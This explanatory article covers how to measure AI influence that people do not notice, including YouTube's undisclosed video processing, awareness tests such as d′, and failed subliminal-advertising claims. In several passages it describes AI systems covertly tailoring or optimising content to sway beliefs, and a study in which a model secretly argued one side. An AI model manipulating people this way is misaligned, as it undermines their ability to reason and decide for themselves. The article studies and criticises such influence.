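# Evaluating AI Influence That People Do Not Notice

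## What does it mean for AI influence to go unnoticed?

Artificial intelligence can change what people see, hear and read in ways too slight to notice. Software smooths a speaker's skin in a video, brightens a smile during a call or rewords a sentence in a message. Such changes may alter how trustworthy a person seems or how good an argument sounds. Psychologists studied hidden influence long before AI, much of it in advertising, and AI developers and regulators now have their own reasons to measure it. It is hard to measure, partly because "unnoticed" can mean at least three different things, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

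### One portrait, three cases

A subliminal stimulus is one too brief or too faint for a person to perceive consciously. For example, a campaign video might show a candidate's portrait for a few hundredths of a second between two ordinary frames, and viewers might afterwards say, sincerely, that they saw no face.

In an unnoticed alteration, a person perceives something but does not realise that anyone has changed it. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) used morphing software to make candidates' faces subtly resemble those of more than 1,000 American voters. Across three studies in separate elections, they found that voters based their decisions partly on the resemblance. According to a report from Stanford University, where the researchers worked, none of the people swayed by the blended pictures could tell that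 the pictures were blends.

Finally, suppose that nobody edits the portrait. The candidate is good-looking. The voter sees the photograph, knows that a campaign chose it, votes for him and gives his tax policy as the reason. *Physical attractiveness, issue agreement, and assimilation effects in candidate appraisal* (Schubert, Curran and Strungaru, 2011) notes that people regularly vote for the more attractive candidate. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for the tendency to credit a person who has one good trait with unrelated good ones. If the candidate's looks changed the vote, the voter was under an unrecognised influence, meaning an effect on belief or choice that the person does not attribute to its cause, even when the cause was in plain sight. An AI system could have this kind of influence without editing anything, for example by picking, from forty genuine photographs of the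 candidate, the one each voter is most likely to respond well to.

An unnoticed alteration and an unrecognised influence often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A voter who says "I just liked his face" has recognised what influenced her, but she doesn't know that the candidate's face was blended with her own. Another voter may notice the retouching at once and think it vain, yet it still improves his opinion of the candidate, which he attributes to the candidate's tax policy.

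An adversarial perturbation is a borderline case between the flashed portrait and the altered one. It is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In a photograph, the change can be so faint that a viewer would miss it even with the original alongside. It still counts as an unnoticed alteration, because the viewer sees the photograph. Most retouching, by contrast, goes unnoticed because people see only one version, though anyone could see the difference with both side by side.

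### Why "subliminal" is usually the wrong word

People have to read a chatbot's answer or look at a retouched face to be affected by it, so most AI influence falls under unnoticed alteration or unrecognised influence. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) reviews the techniques that worry ethicists most: adverts matched to a person's predicted personality, interfaces that steer choices by how they present options, biased search rankings, and recommender systems that feed outrage. None of them presents a stimulus that the person cannot perceive.

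The European Union's AI Act still uses the word "subliminal", prohibiting certain harmful systems that use "subliminal techniques". The legal scope of that phrase is a separate question, but the European Commission's briefings on the original proposal gave the example of an inaudible sound in a lorry cab that pushes the driver to stay on the road longer than is safe. Cohen (2023), a legal scholar, objected that this concept is inadequate to the real threat, which is a machine's growing ability to find and exploit the weak points in a particular person's decision-making.

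Bermúdez and colleagues keep the term "subliminal" but broaden it to cover any technique where the person is likely to remain unaware of the influence attempt, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and beliefs. A shopper may recognise an advert, and even feel its effect, without knowing that software chose the slogan to suit her personality. This definition has much to recommend it as a reading of the law. It is less useful for measurement because it puts a flashed portrait and a well-chosen photograph in the same category, and, as Bermúdez and colleagues themselves say, each kind of unawareness needs its own check.

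On Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) criticizes an article on AI negotiation agents for basing its fears on a famous study of unconscious priming. Later researchers failed to reproduce the study's main result. The post argues that an AI agent doesn't need such methods because it can openly flatter, create urgency and choose arguments to suit the listener. That seems right about where the larger risk lies. But the post describes this as influence with the target's awareness, which confuses awareness of what the agent says with awareness of its effect. A buyer can hear every word of the flattery and still attribute the purchase to the price.

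### Persuasion and manipulation

Influence can go unnoticed without being manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

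Writers disagree about how much manipulation depends on secrecy. Many define manipulation as hidden influence, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness as a feature that distinguishes it from persuasion. The paper also gives the standard counterexample, the guilt trip, which can work on people who know exactly what the other person is doing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes the weaker view that covertness is common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

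The weaker view also fits cases where influence is hidden but may not be manipulative. In an experiment that Bermúdez and colleagues describe, a car's seat and seatbelt vibrated faintly to convey how much energy the car was using. Drivers drove more economically, including those who reported no awareness of the vibrations. Drivers who were unaware of the influence might have been unable to resist it, but it is odd to call accurate information about energy use manipulation. So an evaluator who shows that people did not notice an influence has not yet shown that anyone manipulated them.

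### What AI adds to older retouching

Undisclosed editing is old. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, recalls that British GQ narrowed Kate Winslet's waist on a 2003 cover without her consent, and magazines did not tell their readers about such changes. More personal editing was also possible by 2008, when the software used to make the blended candidates was already cheap and easy to use. A person still had to prepare those pictures, whereas a platform can run an automatic process on everything that users post. In 2021, some TikTok users on Android phones found that the app had applied a beauty filter to their posts without asking.

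Software can also alter a face or a voice during a call, before the other party sees or hears it, so the other party never has an original to compare it with.

Tailoring is the addition that gets the most attention. In a study of Facebook advertising that Bermúdez and colleagues cite, likely extroverts saw a cosmetics retailer's advert about dancing as if no one were watching "(but they totally are)", while likely introverts saw one about how beauty need not shout. Matched adverts brought in 50% more purchases than untargeted ones, though other researchers have questioned the method. More recent experiments with AI-written messages have had conflicting results. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study that found tailored messages significantly more persuasive and another that found only small gains.

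Another addition is optimisation against measured responses. In its simplest form, A/B testing, a company shows one version to some users and a second version to others, keeps whichever gets more clicks, and repeats. Such testing is now an everyday tool. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) reports that YouTube's 2026 features for creators put AI into thumbnails and into testing. After enough rounds, the surviving version may owe its success to a feature that nobody intended or has identified. This is arguably the hardest addition to evaluate, because the evaluator may not know which feature to examine, whereas with a GQ cover they at least know to check the waist.

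### Showing that an alteration had an effect

The basic tool is a randomised comparison. Researchers randomly assign voters to see either the altered portrait or the original, and everyone then rates the candidate. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in age, politics, mood and everything else, measured or not. If their ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the alteration caused the difference. The result is an average, so it does not identify which voters the alteration influenced.

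How to interpret a difference between two groups depends on what the comparison group saw. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, in which some people discussed a topic with an AI model that was covertly arguing for one side. The comparison group read information cards that were also slanted. The studies therefore measure the effect of a conversation with the model compared with one-sided reading material, not compared with no information. Similarly, a study of how retouching a candidate's portrait affects viewers should show the comparison group the same portrait without the retouching. If that group saw a blank screen, the study would also measure the effect of seeing the candidate's face.

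Studies use different scales, so researchers often express results in standard deviations (SD), dividing the difference between the groups by the spread of the ratings:

effect in SD = (average with the alteration − average without it) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

Suppose voters rate a candidate's trustworthiness from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average, of 20 points. If the altered portrait averages 52 and the original 50, the effect is 0.1 SD. If the ratings are bell-shaped and we pick one voter at random from each group, the voter who saw the altered portrait will give the higher rating about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the alteration had no effect. With an effect of 0.5 SD, that would happen about 64 times in 100.

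Detecting small effects requires large studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) at the usual threshold for statistical significance, an evaluator needs about 1,570 people in each group, compared with 64 for an effect of 0.5 SD. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.4 SD either way, so finding no effect in a study of that size rules out very little. An effect measured in SD also can't be converted directly into votes. A two-point change in trust might change no votes in a landslide but many in a close race among voters who barely know the candidates.

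### Showing that people were unaware of it

An evaluator must show both that the ratings shifted and that the voters did not notice. The second claim needs separate evidence, either from people's own reports or from a test of whether they can tell altered items from unaltered ones (measured by d′, or d-prime).

Evidence that an influence affected people does not show that they failed to notice it. People who know that an interface is nudging them can still go along with the nudge, as Bermúdez and colleagues point out, and a voter can know that a candidate's portrait was airbrushed and still like the face. A change can also go unnoticed without affecting anyone. If an editor makes the candidate's tie slightly greener, nobody will notice, and probably nobody will vote differently.

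The seat-vibration experiment provides both kinds of evidence, a change in driving and answers to a question about awareness. The answers are the weaker evidence because people differ in how sure they must be before they report having felt something. They also differ in sensitivity, and the same person is less sensitive when tired or distracted, so one driver may feel a vibration that another misses. "Unnoticed" therefore describes particular people on a particular occasion, and an evaluator cannot certify that an image or a sound will always go unnoticed.

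### YouTube's altered Shorts

In August 2025 YouTube confirmed that it had been altering some creators' Shorts (short-form videos) after upload without telling the creators. Viewers had begun to suspect something in June. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using "machine learning" to tweak creators' Shorts* (2025), they pointed to faces and hair that looked too clean to be real. The musician Rick Beato thought a clip of one of his own interviews looked filtered, and another musician, Rhett Shull, made a video about the changes for his about 750,000 subscribers.

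In a statement printed by Social Media Today, YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, described an experiment on select Shorts that used "traditional machine learning technology to unblur, denoise, and improve clarity in videos". He compared this to what a modern smartphone does. The comparison is poor, as TechRadar's *YouTube admits it's been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* explains, because a phone processes the picture before its owner sees it, whereas these creators had already approved what they uploaded. A spokeswoman told The Atlantic that the enhancements did not involve generative AI, but the magazine's reporter noted in the article, held in the AI Incident Database, that the term has no strict technical definition. On August 26 Ritchie promised creators an opt-out. YouTube's help page, *Video & audio quality enhancements*, now says that the company may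 enhance videos automatically and that creators can switch this off, but only for future uploads.

By the definitions above, this alteration went unnoticed by some viewers but not others, in unknown proportions. Nobody had told viewers about the intervention, but some worked it out, contrary to Koskie's claim that they knew nothing of it. It was probably not persuasion, since YouTube's stated aim was to make the picture clearer, not to change anyone's beliefs. It could still have influenced people, because a sharper face might look healthier, more competent or just stranger.

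Whether it did so is unknown. No published study appears to have compared viewers' judgements of the processed and unprocessed clips. Shull said his audience would take his work for AI-generated and trust him less, but that harm would come from viewers who noticed the processing, so it is not evidence of covert influence. YouTube called the project an experiment and may have its own comparison data, but if those are viewing figures, they cannot show whether viewers noticed the difference. A proper test would randomly assign people to see one version or the other, ask how much they trust the speaker, and only then ask whether anything looked altered. Creators who kept their original files could supply the clips.

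## How can an evaluator show that people did not notice?

A test of YouTube's processed Shorts would end by asking viewers whether anything looked altered. A viewer who says no may have noticed nothing odd, noticed something odd but forgotten it, or felt too unsure to mention it. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how to tell these cases apart. They have mostly used stimuli that are hard to see, but much of what they have learned also applies to a retouched portrait.

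What an evaluator must show depends on the claim. To call a stimulus subliminal, the evaluator must show that people could not perceive it even when they tried. To call an alteration unnoticed, the evaluator need only show that people missed it at the time, even if they could have spotted it after a warning. To call an influence unrecognised, the evaluator must find out what people think affected their judgement, which tests of perception do not measure.

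### Asking people

The simplest awareness test is an open question. After rating the candidate, voters write down whatever struck them about the photograph. The question doesn't suggest editing, so a voter who mentions unnaturally smooth skin probably noticed it unprompted. If no one mentions the retouching, that is weaker evidence that no one noticed it, partly because people leave things out and samples are small. Even if none of 50 voters mentions it, the true share who would could still be about 6%.

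Funnelled debriefing starts with open questions and moves to more specific ones. For the portrait, an evaluator might ask what the study was about, then what influenced the voter's rating, then whether anything about the photograph seemed odd, then whether anyone had edited it. Finally, the evaluator tells the voter that someone did edit it and asks what they changed. Voters answer each question before they see the next and cannot go back. The question at which a voter first mentions the skin shows how much prompting the voter needed. Only the question about what influenced the rating tests whether the voter recognised the influence.

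The later questions can create suspicion as well as uncover it. In *Imperfect Understandings*, Caldwell, Gedeon and colleagues (2015) gave 80 volunteers a text on common editing techniques, then showed each of them 14 photographs, some of them altered. For each photograph, they asked what attracted the volunteer's attention, and then whether the volunteer believed it had been manipulated and why. Fifty of the 80 said a genuine photograph of a tiny chameleon with a match was manipulated. One reason they gave was that lizards aren't that small. Others decided that the zebra in a genuine photograph of a lingerie shop had been added.

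Telling people about the edit prompts them even more. In one group photograph, researchers inserted an extra girl, and 11 of the 40 people who saw that version picked her out. After being told that a girl had been added, 28 picked her out, but 11 people also named girls who had been there all along. By that stage of a funnel, the answers show what people can work out, which may be much more than they noticed.

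The best protection against mistaking general suspicion for noticing is to ask the same questions of people who saw the original. If 30% of people who saw a retouched portrait say it was edited, and 25% of those who saw the original say the same, the retouching did not cause most of the suspicion.

The wording of a question can also hide awareness. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* (Vicente-Conesa, Giménez-Fernández and colleagues, 2022) studied a visual search task in which a distracting coloured figure usually appeared in the same place. Earlier studies had typically asked people a yes/no question about whether they had noticed any such pattern. This one used a six-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", since someone with a faint idea may well answer no to a yes/no question. The follow-up question also varied across three experiments. People chose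 the most likely location in one, ranked the top three in another, and in the last estimated how often the figure had appeared in each place. Estimates give more information, because two people can choose the same location even if one thinks the figure was there half the time and the other thinks 30%. An evaluator could likewise ask voters how heavily they think a portrait was edited, instead of only whether it was.

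Evaluators also have to decide when to ask people what they noticed. Prieto, Montoro and colleagues (2025) review the trade-off in *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing*. Questions at the end leave the main task undisturbed but depend on memory. Questions after every item record awareness while it is fresh, but they give people a second task, which slows their responses and tends to make them more reluctant to report having seen something. In a persuasion study, asking before the rating would be worse, because a question about editing may itself make voters distrust the candidate. One way to avoid these problems is to split the sample, so that some voters rate the candidate and then answer the awareness questions, while others answer them straight after seeing the portrait and give no rating. The second group's answers measure noticing more cleanly, but they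 can't show which voters in the first group noticed.

### Confidence and visibility ratings

People can also grade their own experience, for instance from "I saw nothing unusual" through "something looked off, but I can't say what" to "I saw what was changed". Or they can rate how confident they are in a guess. In 1884, Peirce and Jastrow pressed two slightly different weights on a person's finger, asked which was heavier, and took a confidence rating from 0 to 3. According to *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016), people did better than chance even when they rated their confidence at zero.

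People who report noticing nothing may have used information they were not conscious of, or they may have had a faint feeling and reported it as nothing. Ratings cannot distinguish these two cases, because each person decides how strong a feeling must be before it counts, and may decide differently from one task to the next. The advantage of ratings is that people report on the experience itself, which is what "noticing" ordinarily means.

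### Forced choice and d′

In a forced-choice test, the evaluator shows altered and unaltered portraits one at a time, in random order, and the viewer must label each one as altered or unaltered. Calling an altered portrait altered is a hit, and calling an unaltered one altered is a false alarm. The hit rate alone doesn't show whether viewers can tell the two apart, since a viewer who calls every portrait altered scores 100%.

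d′ separates the viewer's ability from this tendency to say yes. Suppose that every portrait gives the viewer some impression of how edited it looks. The impressions vary from portrait to portrait along a bell curve, with the same spread for both kinds. Take that spread as the unit of measurement, put the average for unaltered portraits at zero, and call the average for altered ones d′. The viewer says "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off, c. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

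hit rate = Φ(d′ − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

Let z be the reverse of Φ, so that it turns a share back into a position on the curve. Then z(hit rate) = d′ − c and z(false-alarm rate) = −c. Subtracting the second from the first removes the cut-off:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A viewer with 55% hits and 45% false alarms has a d′ of 0.126 − (−0.126), or about 0.25. A more suspicious viewer with 70% hits and 61% false alarms has almost the same d′, despite the higher hit rate. The volunteers in the chameleon study called 50.1% of altered pictures manipulated, but this doesn't show that they noticed half the edits, because they were right about only 61.3% of the unaltered pictures. If the other 38.7% were all false alarms, their pooled d′ was about 0.29.

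Evaluators can also show two pictures side by side and ask which one is altered. Because the viewer can compare the two, the formula changes to d′ = √2 × z(share correct), and a score of 55% corresponds to a d′ of only 0.18. The score also depends on which pictures are paired. In *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues asked 255 people to pick the AI-generated image from pairs showing cars or buildings. People were right only 55% of the time when an ordinary-looking generated image appeared beside a real but futuristic one, because they took a futuristic look as a sign that an image was artificial. Evaluators who want to measure whether people can see retouching should therefore pair each retouched portrait with its own original.

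Poor preparation can make people look less aware than they are. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, flashed a small arrow for 12.5 milliseconds and then masked it with a larger one. In a first session with little instruction, the six participants as a group could not reliably tell which way the small arrow pointed at the three shortest delays before the mask. The researchers then gave fuller instructions and practice, and mixed in some easy trials to keep people from giving up. In the later sessions, the group did better than chance at every delay. The larger number of trials may explain some of that change, but performance at the shortest delays also rose.

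A forced-choice test of whether people noticed an alteration is informative mainly when they fail it. If viewers who have been warned about retouching search for it and cannot find it, voters scrolling past the portrait almost certainly did not notice it either. But voters may still have missed retouching that the warned viewers found.

### Eye tracking

Caldwell and colleagues also recorded where their volunteers looked. The volunteers judged correctly whether a picture was manipulated 56% of the time. When they viewed an altered picture, they could say what had been changed only 27.7% of the time. Those who correctly called a picture manipulated had looked at the edited region for an average of 10.3 seconds, compared with 7.3 seconds for those who called it genuine. So people often looked at an edit for several seconds and did not report it.

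A shorter account of the study, *Accuracy and awareness of image veracity in human perceptions*, suggests that these people may have perceived the manipulations at a non-conscious level. That is possible, but the gaze data are weak evidence for it. The edited regions included a cow on the bonnet of a BMW and Queen Elizabeth II among a crowd of reporters, and people would look at those whether or not they were genuine. To show that viewers had registered the edit and not just an unusual object, an evaluator would need to compare their gaze with that of people looking at a real cow on a real car. The data also don't show whether people became suspicious because they looked longer or looked longer because they were already suspicious, as Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge.

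Eye tracking is more useful for showing that someone probably missed a change, since people rarely notice details they never look at. The picture's second edit was a blurred number plate on the BMW. The plate received 2.9% of viewers' gaze, and only nine of the 80 viewers mentioned it, while 49 said the cow had been added. A questionnaire that asked only whether the picture was edited would have counted most of those 49 as having noticed, even though they had missed the blurred plate.

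### Treating a failed test as proof

People may have been aware of an influence even if they did not score significantly above chance on an awareness test, because a short test can easily miss a real ability. Researchers often conclude from such a result that people were unaware.

The viewer with a d′ of 0.25 labels 55% of portraits correctly in the long run. Over 40 trials, the standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40), or about 8 percentage points, which is larger than the viewer's 5-point advantage over chance. To beat chance at the usual 5% threshold, the viewer must get at least 26 of the 40 right, which would happen only about 13% of the time. In the other 87% of cases, the evaluator would wrongly record that the viewer cannot see the retouching. Raising the chance of detecting the viewer's ability to 80% would take about 620 trials.

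Low statistical power usually makes researchers miss effects, but here it helps them claim one, because the main finding depends on the awareness test detecting no awareness. Shanks describes a meta-analysis of 67 experiments on a form of visual learning that researchers had widely called unconscious. None of the experiments had found significant awareness, but the pooled data showed a small but clear amount, 0.16 standard deviations (SD). The average power of the awareness tests was about 0.2, so a typical test would have missed awareness of the size it was meant to detect about four times out of five.

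A Bayesian test can provide evidence that people were unaware, whereas a non-significant result is only a failure to find evidence that they were aware. The Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another does. Researchers commonly treat a ratio above 3 as moderate evidence and anything between ⅓ and 3 as inconclusive. Suppose a viewer gets exactly 20 of 40 trials right. This result favours the hypothesis that she is guessing over the hypothesis that her true rate is 55% by only 1.2 to 1. She would need about 220 trials, still getting exactly half right, to reach 3 to 1. A Bayesian analysis can therefore show the evaluator that a test was too short, but it cannot make up for the missing trials.

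Pooling people helps more. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, propose tests that ask whether everyone in the sample was guessing. Standard tests, such as the t-test, ask about the average of a wider population and have to estimate from the data how much people vary. If everyone is guessing, there is no need to estimate this, because their scores should vary exactly as coin tosses do. For a two-way choice, the group binomial (GB) test calculates

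z = (average score − 0.5) ÷ [(1/K) × √(sum of 0.25/nᵢ)]

where K is the number of people and nᵢ is the number of trials that person i completed. With 30 people and 40 trials each, the denominator is about 1.4 percentage points. An average score of 55% then gives a z of about 3.5, which guessing would almost never produce, although most of the 30 would pass for guessers on their own.

An average can still hide awareness if some people score far above chance and others far below it. Lublinsky and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared test, which squares each person's distance from chance so that high and low scores don't cancel out. The combined test, GBC, doubles the smaller of the two p-values to correct for running two tests. Its Bayesian counterpart, GB-Bayes, compares a model in which everyone guesses with one in which each person may or may not be aware.

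The researchers simulated samples of 10 to 50 people with 100 to 300 trials each, running every condition 10,000 times. The new tests raised a false alarm in no more than about 5% of runs when everyone was guessing. When a quarter of the sample was slightly aware, averaging 56% correct, GBC was the most powerful of the non-Bayesian tests, with close to 100% power for 50 people and at least 200 trials each. When individual scores lay well above and well below 50% but averaged out at chance, GBC and GB-Bayes detected these departures from chance nearly every time, while the standard tests almost never did. GBC did about as well as the standard non-Bayesian tests when everyone was slightly aware to a similar degree.

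Lublinsky and colleagues also reanalysed 79 reported effects from 15 studies of unconscious processing. All the tests agreed on 61. In six of the remaining 18, only the two new tests found that people had done better than chance. In three others, the t-test and one other standard method found awareness that the new tests missed. The new tests therefore changed the conclusion in a minority of cases, but these proportions may not hold for the whole field because the researchers did not collect the studies systematically. GB-Bayes can also make the dangerous error of supporting unawareness when some people were aware. In several of the simulated conditions where a quarter of the sample was aware, both it and the standard Bayesian test found evidence of unawareness in more than 20% of runs.

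To match those simulations, evaluators of AI alterations would need to show each person at least a hundred portraits, and someone who has inspected that many for retouching is no longer an ordinary viewer. Scores below chance are also harder to interpret with retouching. Lublinsky and colleagues suggest that low scorers may have mixed up the response buttons, but a viewer of retouched portraits might also consistently take the smoother face for the original. She would see the difference, so it wouldn't be subliminal, even though she misidentified the altered picture.

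### Dropping the people who noticed

If the awareness test shows that some voters noticed, an evaluator may be tempted to drop them and analyse only the voters who scored at or below chance. If the retouched portrait still raised trust among these voters, it seems to have worked on people who did not notice.

The flaw is regression to the mean. Every score is part ability and part luck. Luck averages out across the whole sample, but the lowest scorers are disproportionately people who had bad luck. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* (Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann, 2022) illustrates this by simulating a noisy test of 50 participants whose true accuracy averaged 60%. Eighteen scored below chance, but 14 of them had a true accuracy above chance.

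The size of the error depends on the test's reliability, roughly the correlation between people's scores if they took it twice. Rothkirch and colleagues give the formula:

true average of the subgroup = group average − reliability × (group average − subgroup's observed average)

If the whole group averages 58%, the "unaware" voters average 50%, and the reliability is 0.4, the expected true average of those voters is 58 − 0.4 × 8, or about 55%. They can therefore see the retouching about as well as the viewer whom the 40-trial test usually missed. If the reliability were zero, scores would reflect only chance, and the "unaware" voters would be a random selection from the sample.

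Shanks checked this against real data from an experiment in which 40 people searched for a target among other shapes. Some layouts repeated, and people learned to find the target faster in those. In an awareness test, they then guessed which quarter of the screen held the target, so chance was 25%. In the first half of the test, 14 people scored at or below chance, yet they had been 116 milliseconds faster on repeated layouts, which looks like unconscious learning. In the second half, nine of the 14 did better and only two did worse, with an average gain of 8 percentage points. The test's reliability was 0.37.

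In a randomised study, dropping suspicious voters only from the group that saw the retouched portrait also means that group no longer matches the comparison group. The remaining voters may be less attentive or more trusting, and either trait could affect how they rate a candidate.

Shanks recommends two independent measures of awareness, one to select the people who seem unaware and the other to check whether they really are. The two measures can be scores on the odd and even trials of the same test. He argues that it is better still to avoid selection by making the stimulus hard enough to detect that nobody is aware of it. An evaluator could weaken the retouching until the whole sample performs at chance on a well-powered awareness test, and then measure whether that version still shifts trust.

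### Comparing the effect with the noticing

Even with no selection, many studies make a faulty comparison. They find a significant effect on behaviour and no significant awareness, and conclude that behaviour was more sensitive to the stimulus than people's own answers were. *Number processing outside awareness?* (Zerweck, Kao and colleagues, 2021) describes how common this reasoning is in research on hidden primes, stimuli meant to influence the response to whatever follows them. But two practically equal results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, so researchers have to test the difference between them directly.

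Meyen and colleagues developed a way to do this by expressing both results as d′. In *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025) applied it to 80 experimental conditions from 16 brain-imaging studies. The original researchers had taken all 80 as evidence of unconscious processing. In one condition, 43 people viewed masked pictures of faces and houses. Their answers gave a d′ of 0.02, and their brain activity gave 0.08. The original researchers had treated the first figure as no awareness and the second as real processing, but the difference of 0.06 had a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.14. Brain activity was significantly more sensitive than people's answers in eight of the 80 conditions and less sensitive in two.

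An evaluator can easily make the same comparison in a persuasion study. An effect in SD and a d′ are both differences between averages divided by a spread, so if trust ratings are bell-shaped, a retouched portrait that raises trust by 0.1 SD gives the ratings a d′ of about 0.1. If viewers can pick out the retouched version with a d′ of 0.25, their answers distinguish the two portraits better than their trust ratings do. The evaluator could not then claim that the retouching influenced people through information they could not consciously access. Ideally, both figures would come from the same people and pictures. The evaluator can make the more modest claim, that viewers did not notice the retouching when they saw it, without this comparison.

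### The case for unconscious processing

Researchers who defend unconscious processing object that the critics' test is too strict. Prieto and colleagues review the complaint that a forced-choice test measures performance and not experience. A light sensor could tell two stimuli apart without being aware of either. If people's guesses draw partly on unconscious perception, then requiring a d′ of zero rules out the perception that researchers are looking for. In an 1898 experiment that Shanks describes, Boris Sidis placed people so far from a card that they saw only a blurred dot. They insisted that they were guessing, yet they named the letter or number on the card much more often than expected by chance. Sidis did not discard any trials, so regression to the mean cannot explain his result. Whether those people were unaware depends on whether one trusts their reports or their scores. For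 an evaluator of retouching, the reports arguably matter more, since a voter who has no sense that anyone edited a portrait can hardly correct for it.

The argument over regression to the mean has centred on a 2012 study by Sklar and colleagues, who claimed that people can do arithmetic unconsciously. They hid subtraction problems by showing them to one eye while flashing patterns to the other, and found that people read out a number slightly faster when it was the answer to the hidden problem. In the experiment that Shanks reanalysed, 34 of 42 participants scored above chance on the awareness test, and the researchers dropped 25 of them. Shanks showed that a simple model with no unconscious processing could produce a similar result.

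Sklar and two colleagues replied in 2021 that Shanks had exaggerated the problem. Their awareness tests were quite reliable, between 0.7 and 0.9, which reduces the error. With a reliability of 0.8, the "unaware" voters in the earlier example would have a true average of 51.6% instead of 55%. Some error remains, though, and Shanks's model reproduced the pattern with a reliability of 0.76.

They also argued that regression cannot inflate an unconscious effect when awareness and the effect are uncorrelated. Rothkirch and colleagues answer that regression makes people look less aware than they are, whatever the correlation, and never inflates the effect itself. They are right about the statistics, but the defenders have a point. If voters who noticed the retouching were no more affected than those who didn't, noticing would be an unlikely explanation for the effect. However, noisy tests make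 correlations hard to detect. In one study that Shanks cites, the correlation between awareness and learning was a non-significant 0.14, but the data were compatible with anything from −0.42 to 0.62.

Another objection is that comparing two sensitivities has too little statistical power, so the test will miss real unconscious effects. Streicher and colleagues accept that power is often low, but they recommend collecting more awareness data rather than going back to a faulty comparison. They also say that their criticism does not apply to claims based on well-measured reports of what people experienced.

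The arrow experiment by Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues gives the defenders their strongest support, and it met most of the critics' demands. Each of the six participants completed at least 3,360 trials of both the speed task and the awareness task after training, and the researchers excluded nobody. They ran Bayesian tests for each person separately and directly compared sensitivity on the two tasks. At some delays, three of the six could not tell which way the hidden arrow pointed, yet they responded faster when it pointed the same way as the visible one. At one or more delays, each of the six showed a larger effect on speed than on their answers about the hidden arrow. The conclusion assumes that the awareness task was at least as sensitive as the speed task, but the result is hard to dismiss as a statistical accident. It is also narrow, because the experiment measured how quickly people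 pressed a key and did not test whether hidden cues can change whom they trust.

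## Does subliminal persuasion work at all?

Subliminal persuasion, as most people imagine it, means that a message nobody sees can change what people buy, like or believe. This is a much larger claim than the finding that a hidden arrow can change how quickly someone presses a key. Psychologists have tested versions of the larger claim for decades, and several of the most striking results have shrunk or vanished when other researchers repeated the experiments.

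### Vicary's popcorn

In 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, claimed to have increased sales at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, by secretly flashing the words "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coke", as Carey (2007) recounts in *Who's Minding the Mind?* He reported increases of about 57% for popcorn and 18% for Coca-Cola. Other researchers tried to reproduce these results and failed. Vicary had made up the data. After five years he confessed that the experiment was "a gimmick", according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, but his confession drew far less attention than his claim. *Subliminal Priming*, a review of the field by Elgendi, Kumar and colleagues (2018), still presented his sales figures as real results.

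Huestegge, a psychologist at the University of Würzburg, writes in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* that the hoax's fabricated results also affected legislation in several states. Many countries now ban subliminal advertising. Public belief has lasted too. In *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015) cite a finding that 62% of American adults believe subliminal messages continually assault them. They also describe a Republican group's advert from 2000 that briefly highlighted the word "rats" inside "Democrats". It came off the air after a backlash. Some viewers had evidently spotted the word, so it wasn't subliminal for them, and the backlash didn't depend on evidence that the advert had changed any votes.

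A hoax doesn't prove that subliminal persuasion is impossible. It does mean that the most famous evidence for it is worthless.

### Self-help tapes with the wrong labels

Companies later sold audiotapes with hidden messages that were supposed to improve the listener's memory or self-esteem. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991) tested them on 237 people who wanted these benefits and used the tapes as the manufacturers recommended. The researchers varied the labels and the contents independently, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. This separated the effect of the hidden message from the effect of believing the label.

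After a month, neither kind of tape had produced its claimed effect. People improved somewhat in both memory and self-esteem whichever tape they used, and more than a third had the illusion of improving in the area named on the label. Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results study says* reported similar results from a study at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The tapes changed none of 14 test scores, but people who received "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely as those who received "memory" tapes to say their self-esteem had risen.

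Awareness tests guard against people who fail to report something they noticed. These listeners made the opposite mistake and reported an influence that did not exist. Users' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of whether a hidden influence worked.

According to a 1999 article in Skeptical Inquirer, research had convincingly shown that backwards messages in recorded music and words such as "sex" airbrushed onto pictures of ice cubes do not work either. The article therefore leaves these methods out of its discussion.

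### Drink brands and thirst

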